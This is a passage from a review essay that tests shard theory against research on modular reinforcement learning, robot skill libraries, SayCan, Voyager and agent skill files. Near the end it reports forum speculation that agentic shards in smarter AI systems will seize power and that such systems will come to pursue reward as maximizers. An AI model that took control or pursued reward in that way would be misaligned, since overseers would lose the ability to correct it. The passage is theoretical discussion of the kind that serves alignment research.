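These results seem to support modules, but in the Atari games Bacon and colleagues had to add a small correction because options tended to get shorter and shorter. In a later version of the method without any correction, the probability that an option would stop at each step quickly rose to 100 percent, so every option lasted one step.

This follows from the termination rule. If the chooser always picks the option with the highest value, V(s) equals the largest Q(s,o), so no option can have a positive advantage. The rule can then raise an option's chance of stopping or leave that chance unchanged, but it can't make the option last longer.

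A chooser that sometimes picks at random changes this only slightly. If two options are worth 0.71 and 0.70 and the chooser picks at random a tenth of the time, a fresh choice is worth 0.95 × 0.71 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.7095. The better option then has an advantage of 0.0005 and the worse one −0.0095, so the push to stop the worse option is 19 times stronger than the push to continue the better one. If errors in the estimates make each option look better half the time, each has an average advantage of −0.0045 and both learn to stop. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) also attributes part of the problem to noise of this kind.

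An agent whose estimates are correct loses no return by stopping its option at every step, because the chooser can pick the same option again. More generally, options can't raise the best return that an agent could achieve. The agent still takes one elementary action per step, and when it can see the full state, the best action depends only on that state, so a flat policy that lists the best action for every state achieves the highest possible return. Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, conclude that options trained only to maximize return will tend to disappear in the long run.

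An exception to this argument is an agent that sees only part of the state, such as a camera image. Such an agent may do better with memory, and remembering which option is running is a simple form of memory. A flat network with its own memory would get the same benefit, though.

Options can also fail in the opposite way, when one option stays active all the time. The agent can still reach the maximum return, because that one option can contain the best flat policy. An option that is slightly better than the others gets chosen more often, so it gets more training and improves further. The same task reward also trains every internal policy, and nothing in the objective rewards an option for being different from the others, so two options that both run in a state are pushed toward the same action there.

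### Charging for a change of mind

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, argued that earlier work had left out the cost of deciding. A real agent has limited time and computing power, and a good option lets it act for a while without thinking about what to do next. They therefore penalized the agent with a deliberation cost η whenever it switched options.

If an option continues at each step with probability κ, the cost is (1 − γκ)η per step. With γ = 0.99, that is η for a one-step option and about 0.11η for an option that continues with probability 0.9. The termination rule adds η to the advantage. With η = 0.02 and a chooser that always takes the best option, the options worth 0.71 and 0.70 get advantages of 0.02 and 0.01, so training now makes both last longer. The agent keeps an option unless another is better by more than 0.02.

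In Amidar, a game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, the cost had the intended effect. Without it, the agent's options ended at every step. With it, options lasted for long stretches and ended at certain intersections, where the player has to decide which way to go. The scores were less consistent:

| Agent | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
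| Options, no cost | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| Cost 0.02, counting only the current switch | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| Cost 0.03, counting only the current switch | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| Cost 0.025, counting future switches too | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |
| Cost 0.03, counting future switches too | 567 | 2,450 | 392 | 19,745 |
| A3C, a flat agent | 284 | 6,723 | 552 | 28,766 |

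Harb and colleagues tried nine values of the cost on each of four games, and 27 of the 36 results were better than the result without a cost. But small changes in the cost made large differences. In Asterix, raising it from 0.025 to 0.03 lowered the score from 8,700 to 2,450. The flat agent scored higher than the agent with a cost of 0.02 in three of the four games, though Harb and colleagues caution that the flat agent's testers started the games differently, so the scores may not be directly comparable.

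The right switching penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards, because a penalty of 0.02 has little effect on an agent that expects a return of several hundred. The mouse's scores had the same problem with units.

Harb and colleagues' justification for the deliberation cost fits animals better than it fits their own agent. A person who deliberates about every step loses time. The agent's network processed each image through the same layers whether or not it was about to switch options, so avoiding a switch saved little computation. A brain might therefore have a reason to keep its modules running that an ordinary trained network lacks.

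### Other ways to keep options apart

Harutyunyan and colleagues thought the deliberation cost was too sensitive to its setting, so they removed the task reward from the termination rule. The internal policies still learn from the reward, but each termination condition learns to make the option's final state predictable, as measured by that state's entropy. An option that ends in any of four doorways with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that always ends in the same doorway has an entropy of 0. A second network learns to predict where each option will end, and its predictions are used to train the termination condition to stop where doing so would lower the entropy.

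Any single final state would give an entropy of 0, so the objective doesn't determine which one the option should use. In a small test problem, the method settled on the state that the agent visited most. An option that never ended would also satisfy the objective, but not in the intended way. Harutyunyan and colleagues don't have a general way to exclude such options, although their algorithm didn't produce one.

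The experiments compared the method with the deliberation cost in the four rooms, where the goal moved among eight places every 20 episodes and only the chooser knew where it was. Options trained with the cost tended to stop either everywhere or nowhere. The new method's options stopped in a few small areas and behaved differently from one another, and the agent learned faster on average across the settings tested. In a separate test, a planner used each agent's options. Those trained with the cost were hardly better than single moves, while the new ones worked about as well as the better sets of options that lead to randomly chosen places. This comparison was limited to the four rooms, whose bottlenecks make it useful to stop in a few places.

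Khetarpal and colleagues found that their interest functions also reduced the collapse "to some extent", though they hadn't designed them for this. In the four rooms, with a chooser that had no preferences of its own, ordinary option-critic learned options that stopped everywhere. With interest functions, where each option stopped depended mostly on the room, and the agent reached the goal in about 100 fewer steps. Bacon and colleagues had found options that ended near doorways in the same four rooms without interest functions, so whether options collapse there depends on the details of training.

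The simulated cheetah experiment is more interesting for shard theory. After the agent with interest functions learned to run forward, one option moved the cheetah by dragging its limbs and the other by taking long hops. When the reward changed to favor running backward, the first option still made it run forward while the second made it run backward, so the agent kept some of its old ability. With ordinary option-critic, both options ended up making it run backward.

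### Is it the modules or the exploration?

In some tasks, agents with modules do far better than flat agents. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, analyzed several such agents to find out why. In four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push a block out of its way, or push a smaller block to a target in one of two layouts. Every ten steps, a high-level policy either picked one of several low-level policies or set a position for a single low-level policy to reach. These agents did well, while flat agents made almost no progress in 10 million steps.

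The first experiment varied how long the high-level choices lasted, separately for learning and for collecting experience. In two of the tasks, the robot needed choices longer than one step for learning, but extending them further made no consistent difference. Longer choices helped more when collecting experience, with gains in three of the four tasks. Neither effect was large enough to explain why the flat agents failed.

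In the second experiment, a flat "shadow" agent learned from a mix of 30 percent hierarchical agent's experience and 70 percent its own. Nachum and colleagues also let it add up rewards over three steps when updating its value estimates. The shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchical agent in three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. A flat policy could therefore represent and learn the behavior, as long as something else found the useful experience. Adding up rewards over several steps was not enough on its own.

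They then replaced the hierarchy with simpler ways of exploring. In one, the robot switched at random between a policy that pursued the task and a policy that walked to random places. In the other, it switched at random among five flat policies, all trained on the task reward. Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks, but the two methods fell short on different tasks. Switching after several steps usually worked better than switching at every step.

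An agent explores farther if it stays with each choice for several steps. If it moves one unit in a random direction at each step, it is typically about √1000 ≈ 32 units from its starting point after 1,000 steps. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it makes 100 moves of ten units and gets about 10 × √100 = 100 units away. Exploring three times as far makes it much more likely to find the reward.

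Nicholas Jong and others had reached a similar conclusion about options in small gridworlds in 2008. They found that exploration was a key benefit, and that most of the other benefits came from replaying stored experience, which a flat agent can also do. OBELIX's modules may also have helped by improving exploration, since the reward for approaching objects got the robot to the boxes.

Nachum and colleagues also found that separate networks consistently did better than a single network with several outputs, especially for methods that involved reaching positions. Learning to reach a position and learning the task probably interfered when they shared weights, though a shared network presumably also has fewer weights in total. If interference was the cause, it is a problem for the idea that shards form easily inside one network, because shards have to share weights with everything else.

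The study tested only a few hierarchical designs, all with choices of fixed length, and it didn't test whether modules help an agent move to new tasks. Khetarpal and colleagues' results suggest that modules sometimes do.

### Thirty billion steps of NetHack

These agents may have had too little experience for modules to become useful. Flat agents routinely train on billions of steps, while most agents with options have had only millions. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) closed this gap in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* with a program that ran at least 35 times faster than four earlier hierarchical methods. They trained agents for 30 billion steps, which took about two weeks, on NetHack, a difficult dungeon game in which a successful attempt can take tens of thousands of steps.

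The agent SOL has one option for raising the game score and one for regaining health. Each option has its own reward, and a controller learns from the score which option to run and for how long, from 1 to 128 steps. One network represents the controller and both options, and an extra input selects which of them it acts as. SOL's modules therefore share almost all their weights, and that input distinguishes them.

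The baselines separate the effect of the modules from the effect of the additional rewards:

| | Learns from the task reward only | Also gets the options' rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Flat agent | Low score | About the same low score |
| Agent with options | About the same low score | Clearly higher score, still rising at the end |

Neither the modules nor the rewards helped alone. Henaff and colleagues explain that rewarding changes in health discourages a flat agent from fighting, because fighting costs health. An agent with options can fight for a while and then heal. To test this, they built a small game in which the player has to fight a horde of zombies and retreat to a temple to recover. The baselines stopped improving at about five kills, while SOL kept improving well beyond that.

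In another test, the agent had to move a point through a maze, starting near the goal but on the wrong side of a wall. The reward was the reduction in distance to the goal, so the agent first had to accept negative reward for moving away. Its additional options rewarded moving left, right, up and down. SOL succeeded about 70 percent of the time, and the other methods never did. The flat agent with the same rewards had trouble because the route requires moving in one direction first and the opposite direction later. Rewards for moving left and right cancel if their weights are equal, and favor the same direction everywhere if they are not.

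Flat agents solved all the standard versions of these mazes after enough training, so the harder maze shows only that modules can help with some problems. The designers also built a good deal of their knowledge about the solution into the options' rewards.

Henaff and colleagues think the modules helped with credit assignment, since the benefits of healing come only much later. Exploration could also be part of the explanation. In Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces, a 2026 method, the controller mixes several reward functions instead of picking one, and the method's developers traced the gains to exploration, not long-term reasoning. Training a flat shadow agent on SOL's games would help separate the two explanations for NetHack.

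SOL's options also have the "illusion of control" from modular reinforcement learning, since the value of the health option is the health the agent would gain if it followed that option forever. This is less of a problem in SOL because the controller never adds the options' values together and instead learns from the score what happens when it runs each option.

### Blending modules instead of choosing one

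All these agents except the one that mixes rewards let one module act at a time. Multiplicative Compositional Policies, which Xue Bin Peng and colleagues introduced in 2019, let several act together, which is closer to shard theory. Each module proposes a probability distribution over actions, and a gate gives each module a weight w_i that depends on the state and the current goal. The agent multiplies the distributions, with the weights as exponents:

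π(a|s,g) = (1/Z) · Π_i π_i(a|s)^w_i(s,g)

Here g is the goal and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This amounts to adding logits, with a learned weight for each module in each context.

The modules' distributions are bell curves, so the result is easy to calculate. Suppose one module proposes bending a knee to 20 degrees, with a standard deviation of 10, and another proposes 50 degrees with a standard deviation of 5. If both weights are 1, the combined distribution centers on

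(20/100 + 50/25) / (1/100 + 1/25) = 44 degrees

because the second module is more certain and counts for four times as much. If the gate lowers the second module's weight to 0.25, the center moves to 35. An agent that picks one module would bend the knee to about 20 or about 50 degrees. Modules can also be certain about different joints, so one can mainly control the legs while another mainly controls the arms.

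Peng and colleagues first trained the modules and the gate together to make simulated characters imitate recorded movements. They then froze the modules and trained a new gate for each new task, such as carrying an object or dribbling a ball to a target. The baselines included option-critic and a mixture that picks one module at each step. Several methods did well on easy tasks, such as moving in a given direction, but blending the modules did clearly better on harder ones such as dribbling.

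Some modules were most active when a walking character's left foot was on the ground, and others when its right foot was. They had specialized, but not by goal. Only the gate could see the goal, so no single module could learn to handle every goal alone, which probably helped the modules stay different. The advantage over the baselines is evidence that blending is a good way to reuse modules for controlling a body, where many joints have to move at once. In a game with a single joystick, there may be much less to blend.

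### What this means for shards

These experiments count against the idea that reward alone will keep modules separate. Option-critic's conditions are close to ideal for this, since the agent starts with several modules, varied situations and a reward, and only has to use the modules differently. It sometimes does so for a while. But Harutyunyan and colleagues report that the collapse happens late in training, so an agent that looks modular partway through may not stay that way.

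The argument about the best achievable return also applies to shards. A network with shards earns no more reward than an undivided network that computes the same actions, so if shards form, it must be because of how learning proceeds. Shard theorists already attribute shards to credit assignment and not to any benefit of being modular. They therefore need evidence that credit assignment produces separate influences in practice and that later training doesn't merge them.

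A shard doesn't have to be an option, though. When option-critic's options shrink to a single step or one option takes over, the agent becomes a flat policy, which is the kind of agent shard theory is about. An Amidar player whose options end at every step may still respond to a nearby enemy in one way and to an empty path in another. Those responses could qualify as shards, and they could be spread across all eight options or sit inside one. After the collapse, the designers' labels no longer correspond to anything, but the network may still be divided in other ways.

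This defense works, but if shards are compatible with both options that collapse and options that specialize, neither result can count as evidence for them. The Seaquest agent's up and down options, for example, would be no better evidence of shards than the collapsed ones.

The collapse favors Turner and Pope's description of shards as active only while their context is present. Training on return alone tends to remove longer commitments unless a designer rewards them, so we should expect step-by-step activation in a network that sees the full state. Their planner, which is supposed to stop the baby from dithering, would need some other source of persistence, such as a real penalty for deliberating.

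The experiments also suggest that separate influences are most likely when the parts differ in what strengthens them or in what can activate them, the two things that define a shard. SOL's options had different rewards, Peng and colleagues' modules couldn't see the goal, and in the cheetah, interest functions let each option specialize in different states. Ordinary option-critic gives all its options the same reward and inputs, so by Turner and Pope's definition there was little reason to expect one shard per option.

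In the cheetah experiment, both of option-critic's options learned to run backward after the reward changed, but the cheetah's body and view of the world stayed the same. Shard theory would predict that the new behavior replaces the old one in this case, because the context that activated the old behavior is also present when the new one is rewarded. A better test would reward running backward only on a blue floor, using a cheetah that had learned to run forward on floors of every other color. A flat policy with a separate shard for each context should keep running forward on the other floors. If it started to run backward everywhere, its influences would be less tied to context than shard theory suggests.

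## Robots and software agents given a library of skills

Modules that learn together from one reward tend to merge or disappear. Many engineers avoid this by training or writing each skill separately, then adding a component that chooses among them. Because engineers build each skill deliberately, researchers can count the skills, or remove some and measure how much performance drops, which is hard to do with shards.

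### Where the skills come from

The most direct way to get a skill is to write a reward for it. Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *ANYmal Parkour*, trained a four-legged robot in simulation to walk over rough ground, jump gaps, climb onto boxes, climb down from them and crouch under tables. Each skill is a separate neural network. The basic reward was always for reaching a target position in a set time, but the terrain, some of the penalties and the conditions that ended an attempt varied. Because similar rewards strengthened all five skills, they might be one shard with five subshards by Turner and Pope's definition.

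Skills can also be learned from recorded behavior. In *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation*, Cockcroft, Mawjee and colleagues (2020) cut 5,000 paths through the four-rooms grid into segments. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the behavior, to give each type of segment its own reward and policy. The method found four skills without the number being set in advance. They then used the places where segments began and ended to define each option's initiation set and termination condition. The options ended at or near hallways, and an agent that used them learned about as fast as one with hand-made options, apart from a slower start.

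This procedure turns behavior into a list of units with a reward for each, which shard theorists seem to need, but the units it finds may not exist in the agent. Here the paths came from an ordinary Q-learning agent that had no skills and got 10 for reaching a goal and −1 everywhere else. The program presumably found four units because the rooms have hallways.

A recording also doesn't mark where one skill stops and the next begins. Many methods cut recordings into pieces of equal length, but *NBDI* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent running a fixed-length skill can pass a crossroads without a chance to turn. The paper's method ends a skill where the combination of state and action is rare in the recordings. The idea is to measure this rarity, or novelty, as 1/N(s,a), where N(s,a) counts how often action a occurs in state s. Suppose the recordings pass through a corridor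 square and a crossroads 100 times each. All 100 passes through the corridor go straight on, so the novelty there is 1/100. At the crossroads, 25 passes go in each of four directions, so the novelty is 1/25. In a simulated kitchen, novelty was high just after the robot had moved the kettle, when it could go on to the cabinet or the oven knob.

### Skills without a task reward

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, produced skills without any task reward. Their method, DIAYN, gives a policy network an extra input z, the number of the skill to perform. At the start of each attempt the program picks z at random, with the same probability for every skill, and keeps it until the end. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state and guesses which skill is running. The skills learn to make this guess easy while otherwise acting as randomly as possible.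 The quantity to maximize is

F = H[Z] − H[Z|S] + H[A|S,Z]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and Z, S and A stand for the skill, the state and the action. H[Z] is the uncertainty about which skill is running before anyone has seen the state. It is as large as possible because the program picks all skills equally often. H[Z|S] is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the state, and training reduces it. H[A|S,Z] is the randomness of each skill's actions, and training raises it. A skill that acts randomly stays recognizable only if it keeps well away from the others.

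During training, the skill gets this reward in each state:

r_z(s) = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

Here q is the discriminator's probability for the skill that is running, and p is the chance of picking that skill. With four equally likely skills, p is 0.25. If the discriminator gives the right skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is log 3.6, or about 1.28. If it gives all four skills equal probability, the reward is 0. If it gives the right skill 0.05, the reward is about −1.61.

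A simulated cheetah trained this way learned to run forward and backward at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but not in a straight line. In several benchmark tasks, one of the skills solved the task although the program had never received that task's reward.

Eysenbach and colleagues think it is important that the agent doesn't choose its skills during this training. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned how often to pick each skill and soon picked only a handful, because the skills it picked more often got more training. In option-critic, one option can take over for the same reason.

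DIAYN defines a skill by how easily a discriminator can tell it from the others, whereas Turner and Pope define a shard by the rewards that strengthened it. Running forward fast and running forward slowly can be two DIAYN skills even if they would serve the same goal. Each skill has its own reinforcement history, because the discriminator's score is also a reward, but that reward isn't tied to anything like juice that the agent could come to care about.

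A shard becomes active because of the agent's situation, while a DIAYN skill is chosen at random and then takes the agent to its own set of states. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that in a grid world the best solution divides the states evenly among the skills. Someone who saw only the trained agent would find each skill running in its own region and could easily mistake the region for what triggered the skill.

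### A selector over five skills

Hoeller and colleagues froze their five parkour skills and trained another network to choose among them. This selector runs 5 times a second and the skills run 50 times a second, so each choice lasts ten steps of the chosen skill. The selector receives the robot's speed and orientation, the position of the goal, the time left and a summary of the surroundings from a perception network. It outputs a probability for each skill, an intermediate target, a heading and a time limit. The real robot runs the skill with the highest probability.

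They compared the selector with sequences of skills and targets that a person had hard-coded for three simulated courses, with 1,000 runs on each:

| Course | Learned selector | Hard-coded sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes and gaps | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| Winding platform | 96.3% | 60.9% |
| Straight line of obstacles | 97.6% | 75.3% |

Both used the same five skills, so the difference comes from choosing skills and targets better. The experiment doesn't show whether a library is better than a single network.

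The selector also used skills in ways the designers hadn't intended, such as using the jumping skill to turn the robot on the spot in narrow passages. Jumping practice had started and ended with random headings on small boxes, so that skill had become good at turning in tight spaces. A log of active skills would show "jump" while the robot was turning. If a shard can also come to do something other than what it was rewarded for, its reinforcement history may be a poor guide to what it does in the finished agent.

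The crouching skill depends on the selector more than the other skills do. It receives a map of heights seen from above, in which a table looks the same as a solid box, and it always tries to go underneath. The skill works because the selector has a three-dimensional view and can start it only in front of tables. Bryson expected a module to detect when it can act, though not when it should, but the crouching skill can't detect when it can act.

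The system contains eight neural networks. Each needs its own tuning, and some depend on others. If a skill adopts a different motion, the engineers have to retrain the perception network, and the selector works only with the skills it was trained on. Hartley and Pipitone had made much the same complaint about subsumption. Hoeller and colleagues also weren't sure whether the modules would generalize to completely new scenes. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) describe a door that opens only if you push and jiggle it. A fixed door-opening skill might fail there, while a more flexible low-level policy might succeed.

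### What merging the skills gained

Two years later, the same laboratory at ETH Zurich tried a design without a selector. *Parkour in the wild* (Rudin, He and colleagues, 2025) trained nine experts, each for a different terrain, and then merged them into one network by distillation, which means training a student network to reproduce the experts' actions. In simulation, the student controlled the robot, and at each step the expert for that terrain supplied the action it would have taken. The student was not given the terrain type and had to infer it from camera images and memory, so it learned to choose among the skills as well as perform them.

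The student minimized the squared difference between its actions and the expert's. When it can't tell which expert applies, it minimizes this error by averaging their actions. If one expert would bend a knee to 20 degrees and the other to 80, the student bends it to 50, which may be wrong on both terrains. The distilled policy performed worse than the individual experts and did not generalize far. Rudin and colleagues attribute this to the existence of several distinct right answers.

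They then trained the student further by reinforcement learning, without experts, on the nine terrains and 15 scans of real rubble from search-and-rescue training sites. It got better at the original terrains and learned to cross harder ones for which they had not been able to train an expert directly. It also learned to move its body so that its cameras could see an obstacle better. They also tested their older selector design, which tended to get stuck solving only some of the terrains. Rudin helped to develop both designs, so this finding comes from one of the older design's own developers.

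Mai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ParkourFormer*, compared both approaches on a simulated humanoid. The figures are the percentages of successful crossings, averaged over nine kinds of terrain in the first column and on unfamiliar terrain in the second:

| Controller | Nine terrains | Unfamiliar terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policies with a switch | 88.4 | 58.6 |
| One simple network for all terrains | 46.7 | 21.4 |
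| One network with four experts and a learned gate | 87.2 | 61.4 |
| One Transformer | 90.5 | 84.2 |
| ParkourFormer, a Transformer that also predicts the robot's next states | 94.0 | 93.1 |

The best merged controllers did better than the switch, especially on unfamiliar terrain. But merging badly hurt a simple network, which used one set of weights for everything and hardly learned some skills. It crossed 94 percent of the rough ground but only 4.6 percent of the upward stairs, 0.5 percent of the gaps and 0.1 percent of the downward stairs. The Transformers can look back over recent history, so their advantage over the switch may come as much from memory as from merging. Mai and colleagues also compared their own system with baselines they trained themselves.

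One would expect merging skills to help most with handovers, because a skill trained alone has never had to start from the position in which another skill leaves the robot. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes an extreme case. Its developers trained a humanoid's walking policy and several whole-body skills separately, and the walking policy had no way to start the others, so the robot tried to walk through an obstacle. The developers then merged the policies and fine-tuned the result with a training signal that encouraged the robot to move like a walker until it passed a trigger point, and like someone performing the skill after that.

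Hoeller and colleagues report that their robot switched between separate skills smoothly and unnoticeably. They had trained the selector using the actual skills, so it could learn which switches worked. A robot with a library of skills can therefore switch between them well if something learns when to switch.

### Soccer with two skills in one network

Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started with only two skills. A 51-centimeter humanoid learned in simulation to get up from the floor and, separately, to score against an opponent that fell over almost immediately. A single new network then learned the full one-against-one game while a penalty kept it close to whichever skill applied. The designers supplied the rule for this. If the robot was upright, the soccer skill applied, and otherwise the get-up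 skill did. In each state the network maximized

(1 − λ) · E[Q(s,a)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_skill)

where Q estimates the return in the game, KL measures how much the network's action probabilities differ from the skill's, and λ lies between 0 and 1. While the expected return is low, λ rises toward 1 and the network mostly copies the skill. Once the return passes a threshold, λ falls to 0 and the network is free to change what it copied.

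On the real robot, the trained agent walked at 0.57 meters per second, compared with 0.20 for a hand-written controller, and got up in 0.93 seconds instead of 2.52. When it had to get up and score within ten seconds, it succeeded in 29 of 50 attempts. Training without the two skills failed. Depending on the reward, the agent either rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg, or got up and stood still.

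Haarnoja and colleagues write that the agent learned effective transitions between the two skills and went beyond any simple scheduling of them. But their main comparisons don't isolate the effect of merging the skills. The hand-written controller is weaker in several ways, and training without the skills shows only what they contributed, probably by making exploration easier, as modules did for Nachum and colleagues' robots.

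### Whether the skills stay identifiable

After the skills are merged into one policy, there is no explicit switch that shows which skill the robot is using. Haarnoja and colleagues looked for structure in the robot's movements by compressing the paths of its 20 joint angles into three dimensions. The many ways of walking and running formed one dense ball, while kicking and getting up formed four distinct loops.

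Some units were still visible in the behavior, but they didn't match the two that the designers had put in, because the soccer skill had split into a continuum of gaits and some kicks. Haarnoja and colleagues suggest that getting up may have stayed distinct because the training penalty steered it toward one particular motion, and that kicks may have done so because there are few ways to swing a leg as fast as possible. A loop in joint space may therefore reflect the shape of the body rather than a separate circuit, and finding out which requires looking inside the network.

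A policy can also be built with an output that shows which skill is active. In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave their four-legged robot one policy with a gait output. The robot trots when the output is below 0.5 and bounds when it is 0.5 or higher. On stairs, it trotted when commanded to go 1 meter per second and bounded at 4.3. The output was available along a 1.1-kilometer campus route and a 0.34-kilometer forest trail, so an observer could see which gait the policy had selected at every moment.

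This number is about as close as a robot comes to displaying which influence is active, but we can learn less from it than it seems. It is the same whether the robot is bounding over logs or up high steps. The policy also adds a correction to the selected gait's torque, so a reading of "trot" doesn't mean that the trotting skill alone is moving the legs. Kang and colleagues chose in advance the two gaits that the number distinguishes, after testing five and keeping the pair that complemented each other best.

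### SayCan's rule for choosing a skill

SayCan, which Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google introduced in 2022, chooses among several hundred skills for a robot that works in a kitchen. Its rule is exact enough to compare with a shard's bid:

score(skill) = p(description | instruction) × p(success | state)

A language model supplies the first factor, how likely the skill's description is as the next step in carrying out the instruction. The second factor is the skill's value in the current state, learned by reinforcement learning. Because the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this value estimates the skill's chance of succeeding from that state.

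Suppose someone has spilled a drink and asks for help. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6, "find a sponge" 0.3 and "pick up the apple" 0.1. There is an apple in front of the robot but no sponge, so the chance of success is 0.05 for picking up the sponge and 0.9 for each of the other two skills. Multiplying the two numbers for each skill gives scores of 0.03, 0.27 and 0.09, so the robot looks for a sponge. Once it has found one, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.8, which would raise that skill's score to 0.48, the highest. The program adds each chosen step to the text that the language model reads and repeats the process until the model rates "done" highest.

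On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, the robot chose a correct sequence of skills 84 percent of the time and carried out the task 74 percent of the time. Without the success estimates, it chose a correct sequence 67 percent of the time.

SayCan's rule has the same form as the interest functions of Khetarpal and colleagues. Multiplying scores doesn't cause the trouble here that it caused for the mouse, because both factors are probabilities, which are never negative and have a meaningful zero. A skill that cannot work gets a score near zero, however relevant it sounds.

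The two factors also separate relevance from feasibility. The robot may be likely to succeed at picking up the apple even when that isn't relevant to its task. Turner and Pope have a single notion of activation for a shard, and it isn't clear whether the juice shard of a baby strapped into a high chair would be inactive, or active but frustrated. In the equivalent case, SayCan gives the relevant skill a low score because it is infeasible.

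SayCan's weakness is that a skill may fail despite a high success estimate, and the text then records the step as if it had worked. The estimate is a forecast made before the skill runs, whereas Gat wanted his modules to check afterward whether they had worked.

### Planning and control in newer robots

Several leading robot systems of 2025 and 2026 still separate slow planning from fast control but no longer have a fixed list of skills. In GR00T N1, which NVIDIA released in 2025, a vision-language model interprets the scene and instruction 10 times a second, and a second network generates movements 120 times a second. NVIDIA trained the two together, as Figure did with Helix. Figure's Helix 02, from January 2026, adds a third network for balance that runs 1,000 times a second. The company says this network replaced more than 100,000 lines of hand-written code.

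Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) uses two separately usable models. One plans the task and sends each step in ordinary language to the other, which moves the robot. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (2025) uses one model for both jobs. It first outputs the next subtask in words, such as picking up a pillow, and then produces the movements. The company reports that robots running π0.5 cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

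The planner thus specifies a skill with a sentence instead of a number from a list. It can output an instruction that nobody defined as a skill, and the movement network may or may not be able to carry it out. It is hard to count the skills in such a system, because "pick up the cup" and "pick up the mug" could use the same computations or slightly different ones, and the robot's builders didn't have to decide which. Shard theorists have the same difficulty counting the shards for juice and lollipops.

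### Skills as programs and instruction files

Software agents can store skills as text. Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, plays the building and survival game Minecraft by having the language model GPT-4 write short programs. When a program works, Voyager stores it with a description. For a new task, it retrieves the five programs whose descriptions fit best and shows them to GPT-4, which can call them in the next program it writes.

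Wang and colleagues also tested Voyager without its skill library, and it kept discovering new items for a while and then slowed down. They then put both versions into a new world with an empty inventory and gave them four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. With the library, Voyager solved every task in every attempt and averaged about 18 to 21 rounds of prompting, depending on the task. Without it, Voyager failed one attempt and averaged about 26 to 36 rounds. Another agent, AutoGPT, solved none of the tasks on its own but solved some with Voyager's library, so the skills were also useful to an agent that hadn't written them.

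The test shows that the library mostly saved time. GPT-4 could usually write the missing programs again because it already knew a lot about Minecraft. Similarly, if a behavior returns with a little more training or thinking after a suspected shard is removed, the removed part may have stored worked-out solutions, while the ability to produce them was somewhere else.

Many language-model agents now load skills from instruction files, a format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025. A skill is a folder with a text file of instructions and sometimes scripts. At the start, the agent sees only each skill's name and a short description. The language model itself chooses which skills to use, reading the full instructions when a task seems to match and then following them. The designers did this to save space in the model's input, but it also means that each file has almost no influence on the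 agent until a relevant context appears.

SkillsBench (2026) measured the effect of skills on 86 tasks in 11 fields. It tested seven combinations of agent and model without skills, with skills prepared by people, and with skills the model wrote for itself before starting. The prepared skills raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering, presumably because models already know more about programming. The prepared skills made results worse on 16 of 84 tasks. The skills that models wrote for themselves didn't help on average.

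Voyager's self-written skills did help, but Voyager kept only programs that had worked in the game. The SkillsBench models had to write down what they knew in advance, with no such filter. This gives some support to one part of shard theory, since success determined which skills Voyager kept. An instruction file influences decisions in certain contexts, as a shard does, but the agent can follow a file it has never seen before and was never rewarded for using. Training did reward the model for following instructions in general, so one could describe a single instruction-following shard that any file can direct by becoming part of its context.

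### Shards in agents that reason in text

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can read some of it, if imperfectly. The forum thread *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* is about how the nine claims that make up shard theory, as listed by Lawrence Chan, have held up given this change.

The longest reply is mixed. Its writer thinks shard theory describes current language models fairly well, and animals better than adult humans. The writer accepts that current models aren't maximizers and don't pursue reward for its own sake. But nothing in the theory rules out smarter systems doing either, and the writer expects both by default as systems become more intelligent and reflect more. The original poster had similarly objected that the more agentic shards would eventually take control. But Chan lists "agentic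 shards will seize power" among the theory's own claims, so the poster was unsure whether this was a criticism, or whether shard theory is meant to describe only an intermediate stage.

That uncertainty makes shard theory harder to test. If the theory covers both an agent with many situational influences and an agent that one influence has taken over, observing either won't count against it. The thread contains no experiments, so the participants' forecasts about smarter systems are judgments rather than test results.

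Written reasoning can help with a problem that came up with options, how a network without memory could stay committed to a course of action. An agent that writes "first fix the failing test, then clean up" rereads that sentence at every later step, so the text supplies the persistence that Turner and Pope introduced a planner to provide. Written reasoning also fits their idea that thoughts are part of a shard's context, since a sentence such as "this file may be out of date" can make the agent check things it would otherwise have ignored.

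An agent's written reasoning doesn't provide a list of its shards, because it may include considerations that don't affect the answer and omit others that do. One can test whether a stated consideration matters by deleting the sentence that mentions it, letting the agent continue, and checking whether the answer changes. Omitted considerations are harder to test for because there is no sentence to delete.

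### Influences that have no selector

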